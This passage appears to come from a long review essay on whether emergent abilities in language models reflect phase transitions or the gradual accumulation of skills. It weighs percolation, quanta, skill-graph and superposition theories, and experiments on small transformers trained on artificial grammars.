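Plotting ability against the number of parameters also rules out a test that physicists use. They vary the temperature of a magnet while holding its number of atoms fixed, then repeat the experiment on a larger magnet to see whether the curve gets steeper. When the number of parameters is the quantity being varied, there is no separate size to increase. A better experiment would vary the amount of training text and check whether ability changes more sharply in larger models.

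### One link per node

The clearest example of a threshold for connection is the random graph, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied in the 1950s and 1960s. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* describes it as one of the oldest network models. To build one, we start with a very large number of unconnected nodes and keep adding links between randomly chosen pairs. The quantity that varies is the average number of links per node, c. The order parameter, S, is the share of all nodes in the largest cluster, where a cluster is a group in which every node can reach every other.

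A node is outside the largest cluster only if none of its links lead there. On average, cS of its links do. With random wiring, the chance of having no such links when the average is cS is e^(−cS). The share of nodes outside the cluster is 1 − S, which gives the equation in *The structure and function of complex networks*:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. As S increases from zero, the right-hand side at first grows c times as fast as S and then levels off, so the two sides can be equal at a second point only if c is greater than 1. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) presents this argument with a graph.

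| Links per node (c) | Share of nodes in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 |

Following the links outwards from a node also shows why the threshold is at 1. Each node leads to c new ones on average. At c = 0.9, the trail reaches about ten nodes, counting the first, before it ends. If c is above 1, it can continue through the whole network. The links added near the threshold are as random as the earlier ones, but many of them happen to join clusters that have already grown.

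The transition is more gradual in a small network. At an average of exactly one link per node, the size of the largest cluster grows as n^(2/3), where n is the number of nodes. The largest cluster therefore has around 10,000 nodes in a network of a million, or 1 per cent, but around 20 in a network of 100, or a fifth.

Researchers applied this argument to a kind of artificial intelligence long before language models existed. *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987) simulated a model of human memory in which activity spreads between linked concepts. Earlier theory by Huberman and Hogg predicted that activity would suddenly reach much of the network when each concept had an average of one link. The simulated networks had 100 concepts and each link joins two, so the threshold should come at 50 links. The researchers varied the number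 of links from 20 to 100 and ran 25 trials.

The average share of active nodes rose smoothly, as expected in such a small network. But the variation between trials, relative to the average, peaked at about 50 links. Near the threshold, a few links in the right places determine whether activity spreads widely or stays close to its source. So a transition in a small system can show up as greater variation between repeated runs, even when the average rises smoothly.

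The threshold of one link per node depends on random wiring, and Newman emphasises that real networks are not wired randomly. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, two neighbours of the same neuron are linked to each other 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if the wiring were random. The number of links per node also tends to vary much more in real networks than in a random graph, which moves the threshold. If every node has exactly one link, the average is 1 but the network consists only of pairs. If 1 per cent of the nodes have ten links each and the rest have none, the average is 0.1, yet practically all the linked nodes form one cluster.

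A rule for choosing links can also move the threshold. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) describes an idea that Dimitris Achlioptas proposed in 2000, in which each step offers two possible links and a rule picks one. A rule that always picks the link creating the smaller new cluster delays the appearance of a large one. Simulations of very large networks suggested that the large cluster then appeared in a jump, but mathematicians later proved that the transition is continuous in the limit of infinite network size. This mistake is a reason to be cautious about jumps inferred from only half a dozen language models.

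### Switches that add

In the circuit analogy, the connections are designed rather than random. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch that by itself can do little more than pass or block a current. Four of them can form a gate whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and engineers can build any logical operation out of such gates. To add one column of two binary numbers, a circuit takes the two digits and any carry from the column on its right, and produces a digit of the sum and a carry for the column on its left. A common design does this with 28 transistors. No single transistor can add numbers, but eight of these circuits connected in a row can add any two whole numbers up to 255.

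Steinhardt's examples of emergence outside AI include transistors. A few are enough for a radio, 170 for a unit that does arithmetic and thousands for a microprocessor. The blog post *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* gives a more exact version using logic gates. A circuit must add 1 to any number from 0 to 255, with 255 going back to 0. There is a smallest number of gates, K, that can do this, and any circuit with fewer gets at least one number wrong. The post suggests that a language model likewise has a limited number of parameters to divide among many tasks, and that an ability appears when the model can spare enough of them for an accurate algorithm. It presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

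One objection is that a smaller circuit might do part of the job. The post accepts that fewer gates could handle seven-digit binary numbers, but argues that the few extra gates for the eighth digit double the quantity of numbers the circuit can handle. This is true if the smaller circuit can't accept larger numbers at all. But if it copies the eighth digit unchanged, it gets 254 of the 256 numbers right and fails only on 127 and 255, where the other seven digits are all 1, so the extra gates correct only two answers.

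The adder also earns partial credit. Remove all its carry wiring, so that each column simply ignores what happened on its right. A column produces a carry only if both its digits are 1, which has a probability of 1/4 for random numbers. The answer is therefore right whenever none of the eight columns produces a carry:

(3/4)^8 ≈ 0.10

A tenth of the sums come out right, although the circuit has no way of carrying at all. Guessing the nine binary digits of each answer at random would give about 0.2 per cent. Now restore the carry connections one at a time, starting from the right:

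| Carry connections in place | Sums entirely right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 61% |
| 2 | 13% | 68% |
| 4 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 38% | 89% |
| 7 | 50% | 94% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The last connection adds half of the circuit's ability if we count correct whole sums, but the ability grows at a fairly steady rate if we count correct digits. So even a designed circuit, which ought to be the best case for the threshold account, doesn't have to improve suddenly by every measure.

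Some tasks do require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can't solve unless it has enough layers. This is the closest match to the circuit analogy, because no choice of parameter values works below the minimum. However, the minimum applies to layers, so adding parameters without adding layers would not help. It also depends on the problem's difficulty, so a model slightly too shallow for one version may still solve an easier one.

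### Training chooses the wiring

Both analogies leave out training. Links in a random graph form at random, whereas training changes a language model's connections to reduce its loss. An untrained transformer also has all its connections already, and each layer passes its activity to the next, so if any connection counted as a link, the network would be far past the threshold before training began. Supporters of the threshold account would have to say which connections are strong or useful enough to count, and then show that those connections behave enough like random links for the theory to apply. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) attempts something like this for small transformers trained on an artificial language.

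Another weakness of the circuit analogy is that it treats a small language model like an adder with its carry wiring missing. The small model is a complete system whose parameters were all trained together, and they are in roughly the best arrangement that training could find for a network of that size. If the model has too few parameters to learn addition, there is no reason to expect training to produce an incomplete adder. Training will use the parameters for whatever lowers the loss most, which may be a few methods that work only on some sums.

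*Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* acknowledges this problem, citing evidence that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of an efficient circuit. If so, each new heuristic gets a few more sums right, and progress is more gradual. The analogy doesn't settle whether a larger model would replace the heuristics with a proper method for carrying or just collect more of them.

The model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982 is a well-understood neural network with a threshold in size. Each neuron is either on or off, and the strengths of the connections store a set of patterns. Given a damaged version of a stored pattern, the network settles into the complete one. McKenzie describes how physicists then used the theory of disordered magnets to calculate the network's capacity, which is about 0.14 patterns per neuron, close to Hopfield's own estimate.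 Above that capacity, the network produces false memories unrelated to what it was given. A network that must store 140 patterns therefore needs about 1,000 neurons, and a much smaller one will fail badly.

The Hopfield network shows that a neural network can have a threshold in size and that theorists can derive it. But a fixed rule sets the network's connections, so it can't compensate for a shortage of neurons by learning regularities in the patterns, as a language model can. Above its threshold, the Hopfield network becomes able to recall particular patterns reliably, which is closer to memorisation than to abstraction.

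### Treating a transformer as a magnet

*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) uses the physics most literally. The O(N) model is a more general model of a magnet. Each point on a grid has an arrow with N components, neighbouring arrows interact, and rotating all the arrows together leaves the energy unchanged. A transformer represents each token as a list of N numbers, so Sun and Haghighat treat the tokens as the arrows and attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, as the interaction.

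Attention can connect tokens that are far apart in the text, while the arrows in the O(N) model interact only with their neighbours. To handle this difference, Sun and Haghighat keep only the strong connections and assume that the weak ones do not affect the transition. They imagine the tokens in a space with enough dimensions for connected tokens to be next to each other. They define the energy of a text by multiplying the arrows in pairs, adding the results and dividing by the number of tokens.

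Sun and Haghighat tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model continued passages from Wikipedia for 1,024 tokens at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). At a temperature of about 1.2, the energy curve changed abruptly and the text turned into nonsense in all six models. Above that temperature, the energy stayed high in the models with 7 billion parameters or more but fell again in the three smaller ones. Sun and Haghighat take low energy to mean that a model finds a text meaningful, so they conclude that only models above a threshold of about 7 billion parameters can recognise that they are producing nonsense.

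The best evidence for Sun and Haghighat's mapping is that two estimates of the number of dimensions roughly match. They calculate from the shape of the energy curves that the imagined space has 5.9 to 7.3 dimensions, and a separate measure of the text's complexity gives 5.2 to 6.2. But the transition occurs at a temperature of 1.2 for all model sizes, so it can't explain why larger models would be more abstract. The size threshold might have explained this, but the theory did not predict the threshold. Sun and Haghighat inferred it from six models in one family, and it shows only that something differs between the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

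Their definition of energy is also a poor measure of meaning. Adding up the products of every pair of arrows gives the same result as adding all the arrows together and squaring the length of the total. The order of the words makes no difference to this. If the arrows are the vectors that the model assigns to each token at the start, as the paper defines them, then "The tiger punched the panther" has exactly the same energy as "The panther punched the tiger". (A squared length can't be negative either, and the paper reports energies of around −4, so the printed formula probably lacks a minus sign.)

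A difference in design could also explain the size threshold. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters use the same table of vectors for reading and predicting tokens, while those with 7 billion or more use two separate tables. The change in energy occurs between the same two sizes. Because the energy comes from these vectors, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a family of models that all share one design before attributing the change to size.

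### A jump inside one model

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more promising order parameter by measuring internal activity directly. It calculates two quantities at each layer as models process 96 long documents. The first is the distance between a document's average activity and that of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The second is the number of independent directions in which the activity varies from token to token.

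In 156 networks with random parameters, the activity for most documents drifted towards one of two extremes as it passed through the layers. Either the tokens within a document became almost indistinguishable from each other, or different documents did. In eight trained models from five families, the activity settled in a small region between these extremes. The trained models were also much more alike, typically differing from their group's average position by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2 to 25 for groups of random networks.

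Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of its deep-layer activity inside the middle region rose from almost zero to the vast majority. In the same interval, a second measure, which tracks how far each layer's change continues the previous layer's, dropped to nearly zero. This is the kind of abrupt internal change that the threshold account requires, and it does not depend on how a test is scored.

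Song and colleagues drew the boundary of the region from their own measurements, and no theory predicted the jump between steps 256 and 512. A high share of activity in the region isn't enough on its own to identify the transition, because the share was also high before training, when the activity was only passing through. The study varied training, not model size. All eight trained models, which had 28 to 48 layers, ended up in the region, so this transition can't be what separates larger models from smaller ones. A model could also go through the transition without any knowledge of grammar, since the two quantities only measure how spread out the activity is and how well it separates documents.

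*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares models of different sizes and reports an abrupt change in the geometry of their reasoning in some subjects, but not in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a single threshold at which the whole network becomes connected, which should affect every subject at about the same model size. Separate thresholds for separate abilities fit the result better.

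*Phase-Transitional Scaling* takes that approach. It describes each of 12 abilities with an S-shaped curve with its own threshold and sharpness, and reports that this shape fit best in 47 of 48 comparisons. But an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for a phase transition, because it is smooth and almost any score that rises from near chance to near perfect will roughly follow one. The more useful result is that a measure of data complexity accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in the thresholds. If that relation holds for new abilities, researchers could estimate before training a model when one will appear.

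### Naming the threshold in advance

Theory predicts a threshold of one link per node for a random graph and 0.14 patterns per neuron for a Hopfield network, and an experiment can prove either prediction wrong. The threshold account of language models should meet the same standard. Its supporters would have to choose an internal measure, such as how well a model's activity separates agent from patient across active and passive sentences, and then derive the number of parameters, or the amount of text, at which this measure will jump. A jump that researchers notice afterwards is much weaker evidence, because if they check enough measures in enough models, they will find a jump in at least one.

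The physics also suggests that if the jump is a phase transition in training, it should be sharper in larger models. Results should also vary most near the threshold across training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters, as they did across the simulated memory networks at 50 links. Neither test requires a perfect discontinuity, which no finite model could have.

A threshold in size would also distinguish this account from the prediction account, because a model below the minimum number of layers or parameters should lack the structure however much text it is trained on. The account would be hardest to test if every ability had its own threshold, because the jumps would be spread over so many sizes that average performance could rise fairly smoothly as models get larger.

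## Many small skills and limited room

If each ability has its own threshold, a model could gain abilities one at a time while its average loss fell smoothly. Theorists of the accumulation account start from this possibility and have tried to work out which abilities come first and how a larger model uses its extra room.

### The most useful piece comes next

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a single fact, a procedure such as continuing a numbered list, or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Text calls for some pieces more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. Michaud and colleagues also assume that usefulness falls off as a power law, so that text calls for piece number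 k with a frequency proportional to

1/k^(a+1)

where a is a positive constant. Suppose that each prediction relies on at most one piece, and that having the piece always saves the same number of bits. The avoidable loss after n pieces is then proportional to how often the text calls for a piece the model lacks, which is the sum of all the later terms:

1/(n+1)^(a+1) + 1/(n+2)^(a+1) + … ≈ 1/(a·n^a)

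So the avoidable loss falls roughly as 1/n^a, a smooth curve like those researchers measure. When a = 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.645. The terms after the tenth add up to 0.095, or 5.8 per cent of the total.

| Pieces learned | Need still unmet if a = 1 | Need still unmet if a = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
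| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |

With a = 1, the hundredth piece covers only 0.006 per cent of the need, so learning it would not visibly change a plot of the average loss.

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters has room for ten times as many pieces. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a piece. With a = 1, the hundredth piece comes up a hundred times less often than the tenth, so going from 10 pieces to 100 takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the text.

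### Looking for the pieces

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to have the structure it assumes. They created 500 tasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Extra digits identified the task, and some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different point for each task, while the average over all the tasks followed a smooth power law. Wider networks and larger training sets solved more of the tasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The experiment shows that many small jumps can produce a smooth scaling law, but it can't show that language has this structure.

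Real models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on six models from the Pythia family, after leaving out a seventh that did not fit the curve. If the theory is right, the last column of the table applies, and halving the unmet need takes about 4,200 times as many pieces. They also tracked the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. The loss fell in one drop on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes, which they attribute to most tokens depending on several pieces.

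That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops might be noise.

Michaud and colleagues looked for the individual skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters during training. In most groups, the model was predicting the same token every time. But one group consisted of continuations of number sequences, with many different numbers as the right answer, which looks like an abstract rule. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted 1.08. They used only the smallest Pythia model and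 only tokens it already predicted with confidence, so we can't tell from the groups what a larger model adds.

Fitting the scaling curve also isn't strong evidence that models learn many small skills, because a theory that doesn't involve skills can fit it too. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two statistics to predict how fast the loss falls with more training text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and the second is how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it closely matches the results from small models trained on two collections of text.

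### Room, text and prerequisites

The quanta theory makes a more distinctive prediction about how parameters and text interact. It predicts that a model stops learning new pieces when it runs out of either room or text, so a model with room for 100 pieces learns no more from a text that could teach it 1,000 than from one that could teach it 100. The usual scaling formula adds a term for parameters to a term for text, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size.

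Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens of text, which could be repeated during training. Less text hurt the larger models more, which the quanta theory implies but the usual formula doesn't. But their own formula, in which the two limits blend gradually into each other, fitted the results best, ahead of one that Michaud published in 2026. The result supports the idea of a shared limit on what a model can learn, but such a limit would exist whether or not knowledge comes in pieces.

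The theory's biggest simplification is probably its assumption that pieces are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for ignoring how skills build on one another. A model can hardly learn long division before subtraction, however often the text calls for long division. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill allows the next to start, so a rare skill doesn't have to take much longer to learn than a common one.

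Michaud's later work also takes prerequisites into account. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Michaud and co-authors in which broad training gives a model the prerequisites for a narrow skill. It also cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Another paper it cites divided the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. These findings support the idea that models learn different skills at different times, but frequency alone doesn't determine the order.

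### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, begin with the fact that understanding most texts requires several skills at once. One of their examples is Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader has to know about pronouns, causes, councils and protests to work out who "they" are.

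Arora and Goyal describe a graph that links each text to k skills chosen at random. A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts using that skill on which it answers comprehension questions correctly. The random links limit how much the model's errors can be concentrated on a few skills, because any text that uses a hard skill also uses k − 1 others. A low enough error rate therefore guarantees reasonable competence at most skills.

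The same guarantee extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of texts, and we join the texts at random into pairs. If we count a pair as a failure when the model fails on either text, it fails on at most 10 per cent of the pairs. Each text uses k random skills, so each pair uses 2k, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. Pairs of texts are then linked to pairs of skills in the same way that single texts are linked to single skills. So the theory's guarantee for single skills at an error rate of 10 per cent also holds for pairs of skills at an error rate of 5 per cent.

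Under the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing a model's parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves its avoidable loss. The first such increase extends the guarantee of competence from single skills to pairs, and the second extends it to groups of four. With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four. No training text contains that many groups, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must be handling combinations it has never seen.

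This is a good reply to the claim that language models only repeat their training text, but it is less useful as an explanation of why they generalise, because Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given. That law describes the loss on new text, which in their theory consists largely of new combinations of skills. A model that predicts such text well must already generalise, and Arora and Goyal work out how much. They also predict that the improvement is gradual, and prefer to call it "slow emergence".

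### A learner that needs one easy text

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) adds a learning process to the same graph and gets a much more abrupt result. Its simplest learner picks up a skill from a text if that skill is the only unfamiliar one in it. At first, the learner gets nothing from a text with two unfamiliar skills. But once it has learned a skill, it recognises it in every text. This may leave another text with only one unfamiliar skill, which the learner can then pick up, so the learning can spread.

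Let c be the average number of skills in a text, R the number of training texts per skill, and q the share of skills still unlearned at the end. Each skill appears in cR texts on average, and each of those has a probability of e^(−cq) of containing no other unlearned skill. A skill stays unlearned if none of its texts can teach it, so

q = e^(−cR·e^(−cq))

Starting with every skill unlearned and applying the equation repeatedly gives these results:

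| Training texts per skill (R) | Skills learned, two per text | Skills learned, five per text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 57% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 7% |
| 2 | 98% | 11% |
| 2.4 | 99% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 99% | over 99.99% |

With an average of two skills per text, about 27 per cent of texts contain exactly one skill, and learning is gradual. With an average of five, only 3 per cent do, and learning barely starts until there are enough of these easy texts. The model then learns nearly all the skills in a cascade. The equation produces this jump only if texts have more than about 2.7 skills on average.

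A theory about many separate skills can still predict a single threshold, much like the one for random graphs. Liao and colleagues find that when there are several classes of skills and texts, the classes tend to emerge together, because progress in one class makes the texts in another easier. If specialised skills require basic ones, there are two thresholds, one for each stage of training. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds more levels to the graph, so that concepts lead to basic skills and basic skills lead to advanced ones.

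The numbers in the table don't apply to real models, which usually can't master a skill from one text. A real model can also learn a little from a text with several unfamiliar skills, so it can make some progress without an easy text. This should make the jump more gradual.

### More features than dimensions

Features can share room in a network, whereas the quanta theory treats that room as a number of slots. A model's width is how many numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 1,000 numbers could hold only 1,000 features. In superposition, the directions overlap, so a network holds more features than it has dimensions.

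Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

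Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present with a strength of 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. The network sets negative readings to zero, and it can remove the small positive ones by subtracting a constant. This correction fails if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, because each then has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. But if each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 8 per cent of cases, so storing all five is worth an occasional mistake.

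Language models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network may therefore simulate a much larger one, with some noise. Their small networks left out the least important features, which suggests that a wider network would have room for rarer ones.

### More features or clearer ones?

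Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that this is only one of two possibilities. They trained similar small networks with many more features and adjusted the training procedure to control how much the features overlapped. With weak superposition, a network represented only the most common features, and its loss matched the total frequency of those it left out. This is the same pattern as in the quanta theory, with the network's width limiting how many features it can represent.

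With strong superposition, even the narrow networks represented all the features, so widening them only reduced the interference between features. If we pack many directions into m dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference and the loss it causes. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as a few features weren't much more common than the rest.

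Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between features in the output layer, which turns the model's activity into probabilities for the next token. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/k, so *a* in the quanta formula would be close to zero and extra width would bring hardly any benefit. Strong superposition fits the results much better, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites later experiments on language models that support it.

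If this result applies to features in general, it favours the error-reduction account, because the small model would already have the rare features and the large one would separate them more cleanly. However, treating tokens as features comes close to assuming the answer. Models of every size in a family generally have the same vocabulary, and each token needs its own direction in the output layer, so a small model can't leave out the rare tokens. It might still lack a feature for irony or for a story character's goal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the study didn't measure the layers between input and output, where such features would form.

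### Storing a feature and computing it

The survey by Shi and colleagues also distinguishes storing a feature from computing it. Suppose a layer has one feature for "river" and another for "bank", and the model needs a third that is active only when both are. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, but it can compute far fewer. According to a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute at most about m²/log m such combinations if its parameters must be able to specify any assignment of combinations to outputs, because a layer has only about m² parameters in which to record the assignment. A network built for one particular set of combinations can work with fewer parameters.

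It is also unclear when training finds solutions that share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a simple operation to 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Later researchers found an unintended shortcut in the task, and when they removed it, the advantage disappeared and the network handled only half the features. When they changed the training to penalise large errors more heavily, the network used five to seven neurons for each feature. So the penalty for errors can determine whether a small network drops some features or handles all of them imperfectly. Language models are trained with a different penalty from either of these, so the experiments don't show which of the two they do.

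### Why should a piece be abstract?

None of these theories requires abstraction. A quantum can be a fact about one football match as easily as a rule of grammar, and a feature in superposition can represent one spelling of one word. The skills in Liao and colleagues' theory are abstract, but only because they assume that a learner recognises a skill in every text as soon as it has learned it.

Under the quanta theory, models could favour general rules because each rule is useful more often than any single case it covers. But, as with Branwen's sums, this depends on how much room the rule takes. Suppose that 1,000 verbs form their past tense by the same rule, and that the kth most common verb has a frequency proportional to 1/k. The 100 most common verbs then account for 69 per cent of uses. If the rule takes as much room as 100 memorised verbs, a model with that much room to spare should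 learn the rule, which covers all 1,000 verbs. A model with half as much room can't fit the rule, and does best to memorise the 50 most common verbs, which account for 60 per cent of uses.

In this example, extra room leads to abstraction because the larger model replaces its list with a rule. The quanta theory leaves out this kind of replacement, since its models only add pieces to those they already have. Michaud and colleagues mention that scale might change what networks learn altogether, and say that only studies of the networks' internals can settle whether it does.

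Superposition weakens one reason for a model to learn abstract representations. If a model can store many features in little space, it has little need to save room by merging the French and English features for "large". A better reason to merge them is that the model could reuse the same computation. For example, one circuit that works out opposites could serve both languages if they share the feature, whereas separate features would need a circuit each. This is a guess about what training would produce, and it is closer to the prediction account than to the theory of superposition.

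### What accumulation predicts

The quanta theory predicts that a model should learn common structure before rare structure during training, and that larger models should learn rarer structure than smaller ones can. Experimenters can test this by changing the training text. If they make a rule useful twice as often and change nothing else, a model should need half as much text to learn it. A model may learn a skill with prerequisites later than the skill's frequency suggests, but it shouldn't learn the skill before the prerequisites.

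Different abilities should also appear at widely different model sizes, with those needed most often in text appearing in the smallest models, so there should be no single size at which a model becomes abstract. If abilities needed at very different frequencies all appeared at about the same size, that would be evidence for the threshold account and for a cascade like the one Liao and colleagues describe.

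Researchers could use rare features to distinguish accumulation from error reduction. They would pick a rare feature that a large model clearly uses and look for it in smaller models trained on the same text. If the smaller models lack it, the larger model has learned a new feature. If they have it but confuse it with other features, the larger model has mainly reduced that interference.

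## Experiments on artificial languages with known rules

To test several of these predictions, researchers need to change one property of the training text and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with English, because linguists have no complete list of its rules, and removing something like nested phrases from a billion web pages would change much else too. So researchers invent languages, generate as much text as they need and train small models on it. They know the true structure of every sentence, so they can check whether a model has learned it. They can also change a rule and train again.

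### A language in four rules

Most of these experiments use a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a string of words and other symbols, each with a probability. "Context-free" means that a rule can apply to its symbol anywhere, whatever stands next to it. Four rules are enough for an example:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sentence → Animal *punched* Animal | 1 |
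| Animal → *the tiger* | 1/2 |
| Animal → *the panther* | 1/4 |
| Animal → *the friend of* Animal | 1/4 |

We start with the symbol Sentence and keep replacing symbols until only words remain. "The tiger punched the panther" has a probability of 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The last rule can apply to its own output, so the grammar also generates "the friend of the friend of the tiger punched the panther" and infinitely many other sentences.

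The replacements form a tree with Sentence at the top and the words at the bottom. A model is given only the words, but it needs some information about the tree to predict them. After "the tiger", the next word is "punched" if "the tiger" came from the first Animal, and the sentence ends if it came from the second.

We can also calculate the lowest possible loss. Choosing a rule for Animal adds 1.5 bits on average, and a quarter of the time that rule produces another Animal, so each Animal in the first rule adds an average of 1.5/(1 − 1/4) = 2 bits. The first rule has two Animals, so no model can average less than 4 bits per sentence. For English, researchers can only estimate this minimum.

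### Grammar first, then meaning

Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Kyogo Kawaguchi and colleagues used a larger grammar in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, which applies random-graph theory to a small transformer. The grammar generates sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, adverb, verb, and a program then fills in the words. A second set of rules, called type constraints, limits which words can go together. For example, the rules allow a man, but not a telephone, to walk to a building.

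The language has 900 entities (the subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes such as humans. Relative properties are verbs, which connect a subject to an object, and descriptive properties are words like "large" in "The fire was large". Each entity appears in the text with only 15 per cent of its class's properties.

Generating sentences freely made up 80 per cent of the model's training. Unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contained given words made up 10 per cent each. Lubana and colleagues generated new sentences for every training step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of text.

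They checked whether each of the model's sentences was grammatical by testing whether the rules could have produced it. For the type constraints, they extracted the words from each sentence and checked whether the subject, verb and object could go together. They separately checked whether the descriptive word suited its entity. They scored unscrambling by the share of sentences entirely right and by the share of words in the right place. In the third task, they counted how many of the given words the model used.

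| Training steps | Structure learned | Narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar | More words in the right place when unscrambling, but poor results otherwise |
| About 1,000 | Relative constraints, from almost zero to perfect | Sudden improvement soon afterwards in both tasks |
| About 10,000 | Descriptive constraints, starting a slow climb | Slow improvement on sentences with descriptive properties |

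The model learned the relative constraints just as grammaticality first reached its maximum. Soon afterwards, it improved on the narrower tasks, and the improvement came from sentences that required only grammar and relative constraints. This is good evidence that the model was using what it had just learned. The loss also dropped at these points, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jumps.

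At first, the model chose suitable descriptive words just over 10 per cent of the time, about what random choice among the ten classes would give. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memorising the pairs in the text so far would raise this to about 15 per cent, or 20 per cent at best. The model eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent, so it must have been accepting pairs it had never seen.

The paper calls a capability emergent if it improves discontinuously, if several tasks improve at the same time, and if the model is then learning a regularity that those tasks need. The second stage fits this definition well. In the third, the slope changes and accuracy then rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so it is hard to call the change discontinuous.

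### The square-root prediction

Suppose the text has described a man as walking and as stoic, and a lawyer only as walking. The shared property suggests that men and lawyers belong to the same class, so a lawyer can probably be stoic too. In a graph that links each entity to the properties it has appeared with, a path leads from "lawyer" through "walking" and "man" to "stoic". If no path leads from "lawyer" to "ringing", the text provides no evidence that a lawyer can be ringing.

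Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model starts to generalise when such paths connect a large part of the graph. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the probability of a link between any two. An entity leads to about pK properties, and each of these leads to about pE further entities. Two steps along the links therefore multiply the number of entities reached by p²EK. The paths can spread through the graph once this exceeds 1, at

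p = 1/√(EK)

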